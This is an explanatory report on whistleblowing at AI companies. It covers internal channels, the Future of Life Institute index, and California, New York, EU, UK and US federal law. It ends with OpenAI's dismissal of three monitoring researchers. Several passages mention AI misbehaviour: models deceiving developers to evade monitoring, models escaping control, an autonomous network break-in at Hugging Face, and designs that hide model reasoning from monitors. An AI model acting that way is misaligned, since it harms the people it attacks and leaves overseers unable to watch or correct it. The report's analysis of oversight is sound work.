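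Microsoft is harder to compare because the institute does not grade it. The 2026 index cites Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems, including by publishing annual statistics. The evaluator could learn from such figures whether people use Microsoft's system, but probably not whether it would accept a complaint about a lawful launch.

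### Compliance, legal and human resources

At OpenAI, the same team handles written reports to Compliance and calls to the Integrity Line, so using both would not give the evaluator a second, independent reviewer. Going to the legal department or human resources might bring in someone new, but those offices work closely with Compliance on investigations and may also have to defend the company if she later sues.

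AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, that company lawyers must serve "the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". AIWI also points out that OpenAI does not rule out claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report. If the company dismissed the evaluator, privilege might keep her from seeing what its lawyers had said about her. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may add little to her existing legal protection, because companies' internal policies do not normally create enforceable rights.

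These offices still have good reasons to take a report seriously. Lawyers would much rather learn of a false launch document from an employee than from a regulator. Compliance staff, unlike most safety researchers, know how to preserve evidence and question people fairly. The conflict of interest is worst when the company would benefit from not knowing, or when the suspect is an executive these offices advise every day.

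OpenAI has reduced the problem somewhat. AIWI had criticised the legal team's control of the 2024 procedure and welcomed Compliance's larger role in the new one, but it could not tell how independent Compliance was of the legal department, human resources or executives. OpenAI checks for conflicts when assigning an investigator but does not describe a similar check on the manager who must agree to the outcome. A head of product in that position could influence the result of an inquiry into their own launch. A rule that sent such cases to a director would fix this easily.

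AIWI cites two figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission to show how risky internal channels can be. About 75% of people who won whistleblower awards had first raised their concerns internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The figures describe different groups, but if they described the same population, people who began internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25). The true ratio could be quite different. It is still plausible that people who begin internally face more retaliation, because an employer may never find out who went straight to a regulator.

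### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025 AIWI, supported by more than 35 organisations and individuals, began asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It also wanted them to publish results, such as the number of reports, the outcomes, and how many of the people who made reports later left the company. AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that outsiders and employees cannot judge a policy they cannot read, and that such procedures contain no trade secrets.

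Both arguments are strong, and publication has become fairly common elsewhere. In a 2024 study cited by AIWI, 54% of about 70 companies in the Netherlands published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI also says that Google ranked in the bottom three in an evaluation of Dutch companies' whistleblowing systems.

AIWI's evidence about AI employees is much more limited. It interviewed current and former staff and contractors, and reports that a "large share" did not know of or understand their companies' whistleblowing systems. It has also published quotations from an anonymous survey, and Wilson and colleagues used at least one of them. Another respondent, who was not well informed about the procedures, wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". At least one former insider said that managers would automatically learn if an employee had taken training on internal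 whistleblowing.

But AIWI does not give the number of interviews or survey responses, or any percentages. People who distrust their employer may also be more likely to talk to a group that supports whistleblowers. The evidence shows that some employees have these worries, but it is a poor guide to how many. The story about training is worth checking at every company because the problem would be easy to fix.

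A newer survey may do better. AIWI developed it with Coventry University for staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. It covers employees' awareness of concerns, the barriers to speaking up, the available channels and how companies evaluate the concerns they receive. AIWI tries to screen out impostors by asking industry-specific questions and checking for contradictory answers.

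Respondents to AIWI's survey don't have to name their employer, which protects them but could make it hard to compare companies. AIWI advertises that it collects no metadata, but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different data, but the discrepancy might deter a nervous employee from continuing. No results appear to be public yet.

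One company responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

After discussing AIWI's criticisms, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one. AIWI judged that the new text at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI had told the group that a revision was already under way, so the campaign may have improved the policy without causing the rewrite. Anthropic published its policy five months after the campaign began. AIWI credits the company with acting without regulatory pressure, but this is slightly overstated, since California had passed a law in September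 requiring large developers to have anonymous channels.

AIWI also praised Anthropic for committing to monitor compliance with its policy. If Anthropic published what it found, employees could see whether anyone used the channel and what came of it. None of the leading AI developers in AIWI's comparison publishes such results.

Koch has since become more critical of leaving these matters to the companies. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), he cited OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers as evidence of the danger. He has an interest in the question because he heads a group that supports whistleblowers. But the point does not depend on who was right about the dismissals, because an employee deciding whether to trust a hotline will look at what happened to the last people who spoke up.

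### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies in July 2026, using evidence available by 3 June. It scored their whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. Most items come from international guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and the institute added some on AI safety. It relied on published documents and the companies' survey answers, and scored an item zero if it had no information.

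The last column of the table below gives the average grade that a panel of experts gave each company for governance and accountability as a whole. The grade also covers the company's legal structure and how it has treated people who speak up.

| Company | Channels | Protection | Investigation | Oversight of the system | AI-specific rules | Whistleblowing average | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
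| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 | B |
| Google | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 | C− |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 | C |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | F |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. A zero may mean a company has a bad procedure, no procedure or one that it keeps private. The institute used xAI's answers from the previous survey because the company did not complete the new one.

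The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous contact, although OpenAI's policy clearly offers this. A ten would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. But the institute also gave OpenAI a ten for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, and AIWI could not find one in the policy. If both scores are wrong, the errors cancel out.

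OpenAI also got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months. Those marks are fair for reports of misconduct, but OpenAI's policy sets no such deadlines for AI safety concerns. The evaluator could choose an employer using this part of the index and then find that the deadlines did not apply to her safety concerns.

The scores for having an impartial recipient are more relevant to independence. Google received 8 out of 10, Anthropic 5, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI 3 each. Google's higher score is based largely on its own description of rules that outsiders cannot read. None of the nine companies received any points for tracking how well its system works or for having an outside auditor certify it.

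AIWI and the Future of Life Institute reach similar conclusions, but they are not independent. AIWI supported the index's research on whistleblowing and lists the institute among the signatories of its campaign. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had never worked together.

### The companies' case for limits

Companies reasonably fear that employees could release valuable secrets and call it whistleblowing. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have cited the risk to trade secrets in arguing against laws that contain whistleblower protections. That risk is a good reason to control who sees technical material, but not to keep the reporting procedure itself private. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can publish its procedure without revealing any secrets.

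It also leaves employees with few people to ask. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets employees question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The evaluator could ask how long a test of hacking ability normally needs, but since she could not show the expert her logs, the answer might be too general to settle whether this model needed six more days.

False reports are another worry, because an accusation can damage a colleague's career even if an investigation clears him. OpenAI protects people who make honest mistakes, but not those who knowingly report something false or misleading. This is a sensible balance, and companies apparently find it easy to accept, since protection for honest mistakes is the only item on which all five in the table scored ten. Anonymous reports are harder to test because the investigator cannot meet the accuser, but two-way messaging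 solves much of that problem.

The argument from orderly management is stronger. Transformer reports that executives fear their companies could become unmanageable. Researchers at an AI company constantly disagree about risk, and formally investigating each disagreement would take time from the people best able to reduce the risk. OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it in good faith, with sound reasoning and real debate. If so, it tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

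That is true, and it justifies reviewing the evaluator's concern without treating her manager as a suspect, but the review should still have a deadline. Compliance could find out within a few days who had approved the launch and whether they knew that testing had stopped early, and tell the evaluator before the model was released.

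## What the law protects when a concern stays inside the company

A company can break its own whistleblowing policy without breaking the law, so the evaluator also needs to know how the law protects her. Suppose she tells her company's working group that the hacking test stopped after four days instead of ten, and a month later the company demotes her for it. She has a claim under whistleblowing law only if she made a protected disclosure. Whether she did depends on what she reported, what she had reason to believe and whom she told.

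The last condition is the main difficulty, because none of the main laws mentions working groups. Telling a working group probably meets the condition in Britain. In California it depends on who belongs to the group, and in much of the European Union it is doubtful. American federal law would protect an employee only if her concern amounted to fraud on investors or a breach of financial rules. Courts have interpreted some of these laws for decades, but no well-known ruling concerns an AI company's working group, so several of these answers are based on the wording of the laws and have not been tested in court.

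### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, found only two publicly known frontier developers in late January, OpenAI and xAI, and found that only OpenAI was large. Any company that has since started a training run above the computing threshold is also a frontier developer.

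SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", defined in the text on FindLaw as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a death or injury after a company loses control of a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The evaluator tests models for dangerous abilities, so she probably qualifies. A colleague who works on information security might or might not. LawAI thinks a court may have to decide whether the definition covers much of a company's staff or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes. The law leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

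A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* reproduces a provision that excludes a fall in the value of shares from property damage.

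The evaluator's test was about a model helping someone to hack. She could easily miss that when a person directs the attack, the harm probably falls outside the definition, even if many hospitals lose their systems. LawAI reads the law the same way. Her case would be stronger if the missing six days would have tested whether the model attacks networks on its own, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Even then, she would need reasonable grounds for thinking that the damage could be large enough to meet the definition.

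Alternatively, the company may have violated SB 53 itself. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. If the framework promised ten days of testing, stopping after four could be a violation, and the evaluator would not have to estimate how many people might die. If it promised only "appropriate" testing, whether four days was enough would again be a matter of judgement.

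### Who in the working group counts

Under section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code, SB 53 protects a covered employee's disclosures only if she makes them to certain recipients. Outside the company, she can tell the state attorney general or a federal authority. Inside it, she can tell someone who has authority over her, or a fellow covered employee whose role includes the power to investigate, uncover or fix the problem.

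An internal recipient therefore needs authority over either the evaluator or the problem. Her manager qualifies because he has authority over her, even if he is the person who stopped the test. Someone with authority only over the problem must also be a covered employee. A researcher from another team who advises the group at its meetings would probably not qualify.

A group is not an employee, so a court would probably look at its members one by one. Suppose the group has eight members, and one is the director the evaluator's manager reports to. When the evaluator tells the group, she also tells the director, so her disclosure should be protected even if the other seven have no relevant authority.

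Now suppose that the only senior member is the head of product, who does not manage her. He has authority to correct the problem because he can order the extra six days, but he may not be a covered employee. She could argue that anyone who approves launches is managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company could answer that managing that risk is the safety team's job, and that his job is to sell the product. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court appears to have decided the question.

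Having an executive in a working group makes it less independent, but may also be the reason that a report to it is legally protected. An evaluator who reports instead to well-informed colleagues with no power over her or the launch might get a fairer hearing, but have a weaker legal claim if the company punished her.

A company could avoid this trade-off fairly easily by using the group's charter to authorise one or two members from the safety team, who have no stake in the launch, to investigate concerns. Those members would probably be covered employees with authority to investigate, even if they could not delay anything themselves. This reading is also untested, but it stays close to the wording of the law.

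### The anonymous process that SB 53 requires

Large developers must also provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report these dangers and violations anonymously. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused.

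With a launch a week away, the first monthly update could reach the evaluator three weeks after it. The quarterly rule is more valuable because it bars executives from permanently keeping her report from the board. Under OpenAI's own policy, the company "may" notify directors about misconduct, but SB 53 requires it to do so for reports within the law's scope.

Nothing in the text rules out a company naming its working group as the required process. However, the group would have to accept anonymous written reports, since people in a meeting can see who is talking. It would also have to send the monthly updates and make sure that the directors received the reports. These changes would make the group much more like a hotline with a committee behind it.

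LawAI finds several weaknesses in the process. The law does not define "reasonable", so the company's lawyers, or even an executive whom employees might want to report, could run the process. The law also does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which may be easy when few people know the facts. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the process, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the process properly, be identified and punished, and have no claim under this section.

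If the evaluator met the higher standard, the law would help her considerably in court. She would have to show that her report probably contributed to her demotion. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have demoted her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge could order the company to leave her in her job while the case continued, and would have to consider the effect on colleagues who might otherwise be afraid to speak up.

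A company has much more to fear from an employee's lawsuit than from the state's penalty, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Other breaches of SB 53 can carry penalties of up to $1 million.

### California's older law, and New York's

SB 53 leaves in place section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees in every industry. *Whistleblowers Are Protected* (Division of Labor Standards Enforcement, 2021), a notice from the state's labour agency, explains that the employee must have reason to believe that the employer is breaking a law or regulation. Believing that a lawful launch is dangerous is therefore not enough for protection under this section. Employees who are not "covered" under SB 53 can still use the section to report a violation of SB 53, because that is a violation of law.

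Section 1102.5 also protects reports to a wider range of recipients than SB 53 does. They include people with authority over the reporter and any employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation, whether or not that employee works on AI risk. A compliance officer should therefore count, even if she might not under SB 53. California's legislature added these internal recipients in 2013, as Justice Liu recounts in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*

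That case began when a bartender complained to the owner of a nightclub about unpaid wages. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a report can be a protected disclosure even if the person receiving it already knows about the violation. If the head of product had ordered the test to stop, he could not defeat the evaluator's claim by arguing that he already knew what she told him.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) warns that American states do not consistently protect "duty speech", meaning reports that an employee makes as part of her normal work. An employer could argue that an evaluator who criticised a test was merely doing her job. Section 1102.5 rules out that argument because it applies whether or not disclosing the information is part of the employee's duties. SB 53 has no matching phrase. Whether it covers routine safety work is an open question, though excluding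 that work would be strange because the law mainly protects people who do it. The evaluator would be wise to write down that she is raising a concern about a possible violation, and not just file her test results.

The timing of any discipline may also help her. California's SB 497 creates a presumption of retaliation when an employer disciplines someone within 90 days of certain activity protected by the Labor Code, according to CalCPA's *Don't Labor Under New Laws* (2024). The employer can rebut the presumption with a legitimate reason. Whether the presumption covers reports that qualify only under SB 53 seems to be untested.

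If the evaluator worked in New York, she would not need to find a violation. States mostly protect only reports of illegality, but Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough, and that New York also protects contractors.

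To be protected in New York, an internal report must go to a supervisor, which includes managers who can take corrective action as well as those who direct the employee's work. Reporting to a working group that includes the head of product might therefore be enough, though this reading is untested. Reporting to a group of the employee's peers would probably not be enough.

### The European Union

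European law is stricter than American law about what a company must do with a report. The Whistleblower Directive (Directive 2019/1937) requires private companies with at least 50 workers to set up internal reporting channels and have an impartial person or department follow up on reports. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Ganz and Koch want American agencies to have similar deadlines, because people who expect nothing to happen are less likely to report.

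The directive requires the company to give the reporter "feedback", which means telling her what it has done or plans to do, and on what grounds. OpenAI does not promise in its policy to give the evaluator reasons when it finishes reviewing a safety concern, but a European employer would have to give her some if her report fell within the directive. The three-month limit for feedback is still far too long for her purposes.

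The directive does not define "impartial". Its preamble suggests that in smaller organisations the role could go to a compliance, legal, human resources or finance officer, or to a board member. Executives and company lawyers are therefore not automatically disqualified, although a head of product would be hard to call impartial about a launch he had approved.

The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety and data protection, so until recently it often did not cover reports about AI models. Article 87 of the AI Act extended it to infringements of that act from 2 August 2026.

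This makes the evaluator's complaint easier to frame in Europe than in California. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She could argue that stopping after four days fell short of that standard. She would not need to predict 50 casualties or show that the model might act without human direction. The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, so she could report before launch. No court appears to have decided how much testing Article 55 requires.

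Her choice of recipient is harder to defend. The directive protects people who report internally through the channels and procedures that it requires companies to set up. If her company has designated its compliance office and not its working group, telling the group may not count. A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the directive defines internal reporting broadly, as any oral or written communication of a breach within an organisation. That argument is untested, but the evaluator can remove the doubt by sending the same message to the designated channel on the same day.

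Confidentiality supports the same conclusion. Only authorised staff may learn a reporter's identity without her consent, and it is hard to keep a name secret in a meeting of eight people from several departments.

EU directives take effect through national laws, which can protect workers more than the directives require. Irish law, for example, protects disclosures to an employer and covers dangers to people's health or safety as well as breaches of law. Some countries' laws contain their own lists of covered subjects, so a worker needs to check that her country's list includes the AI Act.

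Workers in the EU may also report to an authority without trying an internal channel first. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports and lets the office ask the sender questions without learning who they are. Ganz and Koch's guide calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI, though Koch advised on creating it. During the tool's first eight months, its users could not rely on Article 87 for protection.

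### The United Kingdom

A concern raised in a working group has its best chance of protection under British law. The Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998, protects a worker who discloses information if she reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrong. These include a breach of any legal obligation and danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law.

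The danger can lie in the future, but it has to be "likely", which an appeal tribunal in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) took to mean probable and not just possible. That standard is demanding for the evaluator, who may think the chance of serious harm is only 5%. She could argue that the act requires people to be endangered, not injured, and that an inadequately tested model probably endangers them even if it probably won't hurt them. That argument seems sound, but it has not been tested in a case about AI.

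She also has to disclose information. The Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018) that a disclosure needs enough specific factual content to tend to show the wrong in question. "The test was meant to last ten days and stopped after four" is a good start, while "I'd be more comfortable if we had the full ten days" is much weaker, even though everybody in the room might understand it.

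Section 43C of the act protects a disclosure to the employer. It treats a disclosure to someone else as made to the employer if the worker follows a procedure that the employer has authorised. A company that sets up a working group and invites staff to bring it safety concerns has arguably authorised such a procedure. If so, a disclosure to the group would count as made to the employer even if no member manages the evaluator or can change the launch date. A private chat among worried colleagues would not qualify, and neither would a report to a union representative at Google DeepMind unless the company's procedure allowed it.

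A report to a regulator has to meet a higher standard. The evaluator would need to find a body on the government's list whose responsibilities cover the problem, and reasonably believe that her information was substantially true.

British law places no general duty on companies to respond to a concern. Outside some regulated industries, such as finance, a company need not have a whistleblowing procedure, investigate a report or tell the worker what it decided. The company could therefore ignore the evaluator's disclosure to a working group even if that disclosure was fully protected.

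### American companies with listed shares

US federal law has no general protection for private-sector workers who report dangers, but it does protect some reports about fraud at publicly traded companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, contains two relevant rules.

One provision of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's audit committee to have procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise such concerns confidentially and anonymously. Another forbids retaliation against employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is fraud on shareholders, certain other federal frauds or a breach of the rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

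Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been under these rules for years, and Anthropic comes under them with its November 2026 listing. Its staff gain a route to directors who are supposed to be independent, although a newly listed company has up to a year to make the whole audit committee independent. DeepMind employees in London would probably have to rely on British law, because American courts have generally refused to apply the act's protection to people who work abroad.

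Listing on a stock exchange changes how much a company tells investors and what happens if it misleads them, but it does not turn a short safety test into an accounting problem. Suppose Anthropic's filings stated that it completed a ten-day hacking test before every major launch, and an evaluator knew that it had stopped one after four days. She might reasonably believe that the company was deceiving shareholders. Her case would be stronger than the complaint OpenAI employees filed in 2024, because a listed company has to publish regular reports that people can check against the facts. It would still fail if the company had told investors nothing specific about testing.

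Sarbanes-Oxley covers internal reports to a supervisor, or to another person working for the employer with authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate misconduct". As in California, a court would probably ask whether any member of the working group had that authority. The recipient would not have to be responsible for AI risk. If the company retaliated, the evaluator would have only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor.

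*Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2018, concerned a vice-president at a company that owns data centres. Paul Somers told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and said that the company fired him soon afterwards. He had not reported to the SEC, and he missed the 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley. He sued instead under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which allows more time and gives successful claimants double back pay.

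The Court ruled against him unanimously. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation to the SEC, and Somers had told only his employer. Dodd-Frank would not protect the evaluator either if she reported her concern only internally, whether to a working group, a hotline, the audit committee or the chief executive.

However, an employee can use both routes. The Court explained that an employee who has reported to the SEC is protected even if the employer retaliates because of her internal report. Under SEC rules, she must have given the SEC the information in writing before the retaliation. If the evaluator suspected securities fraud, her safest course would be to write to the SEC first and speak to the working group afterwards. This incentive is unfortunate for companies that want to hear about problems before a regulator does.

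### Bills that could change the answer

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would fill much of the gap in federal law. It would protect people who report violations of federal law in the development or use of AI, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger.

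That last category suits the evaluator because she would not need to find a broken law, and it would not matter whether a human directed the attack she feared. Sayidali and colleagues note that the same standard has applied to federal government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. PolicyRisk's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a summary of the House version, lists supervisors among the permitted recipients, along with regulators, law enforcement and Congress. A working group that includes her supervisor would probably qualify. Whether a group without a supervisor qualifies would depend on the final wording and on how courts read it.

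The bill was still pending in Congress on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written in its favour to the chairman of another committee, which has jurisdiction over it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

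Other bills could weaken employees' existing protection. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that combined new whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies develop models, as Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported. They later divided the draft into 11 bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

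The division dropped the whistleblower section, which does not appear in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The summary does include a clause that would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, and it names SB 53 as one of the clause's targets.

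SB 53's ban on retaliation is not obviously any of those things, so it might survive, but it could become much less useful. One of the two kinds of report it protects is a report that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules. If federal law displaced those rules, employees would have few such violations to report. The evaluator would then have to rely on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which fits her concern poorly. Section 1102.5 should be safer because the bill exempts generally applicable laws, and employees could perhaps use it to report breaches of the new federal rules. This analysis is based on a summary, and courts have had nothing to interpret.

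The clause is also changing. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary, but not the full text, of a version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The clause's effect would depend a good deal on whether "more protective" referred to a state's whole law or to each part of it, since a state could have weaker audit rules than the federal act but stronger whistleblower rules.

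President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, but it has not removed any of these state protections. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Some states may add protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, plans to bring back a bill that would protect AI employees who disclose problems (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

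### The evaluator's report under each law

In each row of the table, the evaluator reports that the test stopped after four days out of ten. She is protected only if her report also meets the condition in the second column. "Untested" marks a reading based on the law's wording, not on a known ruling in a comparable case.

| Law | What she must reasonably believe | Working group | Company hotline | Regulator |
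|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The company poses a catastrophic danger of a listed kind, or has violated SB 53 | Yes, if a member has authority over her, or is a covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem (untested) | Probably, once the report reaches such a person (untested) | Yes: the state attorney general or a federal authority |
| California, section 1102.5 | The company has broken a law or regulation | Yes, if a member has authority over her or can investigate or correct the violation (untested for working groups) | Probably, for the same reason | Yes: any government or law enforcement agency |
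| New York, section 740 | The company has broken a law, or there is a substantial and specific public danger | Yes, if a member directs her work or can take corrective action (untested) | Probably, if the report reaches such a manager (untested) | Yes, usually after a good-faith attempt to tell the employer |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | The company has breached the AI Act or another listed EU law, or is very likely to | Doubtful, unless the company has designated the group as a reporting channel (untested) | Yes, if it is a designated channel | Yes, including the AI Office |
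| UK, Employment Rights Act | Someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, or the company has breached a legal obligation; reporting it is in the public interest | Probably, if the employer has authorised staff to take concerns there (untested) | Yes, if the employer has authorised it | Yes, if the body is on the government's list for the subject and she believes the information is substantially true |
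| US, Sarbanes-Oxley (listed companies) | The company has defrauded shareholders, committed certain other federal frauds or broken SEC rules | Yes, if a member supervises her or can investigate or end misconduct (untested for working groups) | Probably, for the same reason | Yes: a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency |
| US, Dodd-Frank | The company has violated securities law | No, unless she has also reported to the SEC | No, unless she has also reported to the SEC | Yes, but only the SEC |
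| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | The company has violated federal law on AI or failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Probably, if her supervisor is a member; otherwise unclear | Unclear | Yes |

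## Dismissals and silencing clauses

When a company dismisses someone who has raised concerns, it usually gives another reason, and the legal tests for retaliation depend on which reason was real. The best-documented dispute of this kind at an AI company began at OpenAI in September 2026. The three people OpenAI dismissed had raised their concerns informally, on Slack and in conversations with their managers and senior colleagues.

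### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all worked on keeping OpenAI's models under human control. Korbak, who had come from Anthropic, studied chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it is planning something harmful. Balesni worked on the same subject and had been a founding member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute and helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

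All three researchers were outspoken. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. In another quoted post, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation syndicated in Hindustan Times, describes what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written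 a similar proposal.

Korbak was involved in a different argument, about how much access to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced models. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and had made Korbak the main technical contact for METR. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak told colleagues that METR would not get enough access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, a vice-president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

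On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages for their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, in the week of 28 September, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

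### What each side says

*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) includes Korbak's account of his dismissal. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody specified what he had said or when, or put anything in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

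Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He had sent Greenblatt the proposal on model designs, but says he first removed company secrets and got OpenAI's permission to discuss it with him. He also says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and checked in with his managers throughout.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, the company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the company to remove it, but the IT department failed to do so. The executive's messages arrived mixed with her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had no problem with the access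 itself. It might have objected to something she did with the access, but this is unclear.

All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI and say they were not The Information's source. Greenblatt also denies leaking to The Information.

OpenAI has given only general reasons for the dismissals. In its first statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, it said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". KJZZ reports that OpenAI told NPR they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to the Journal's investigation, OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

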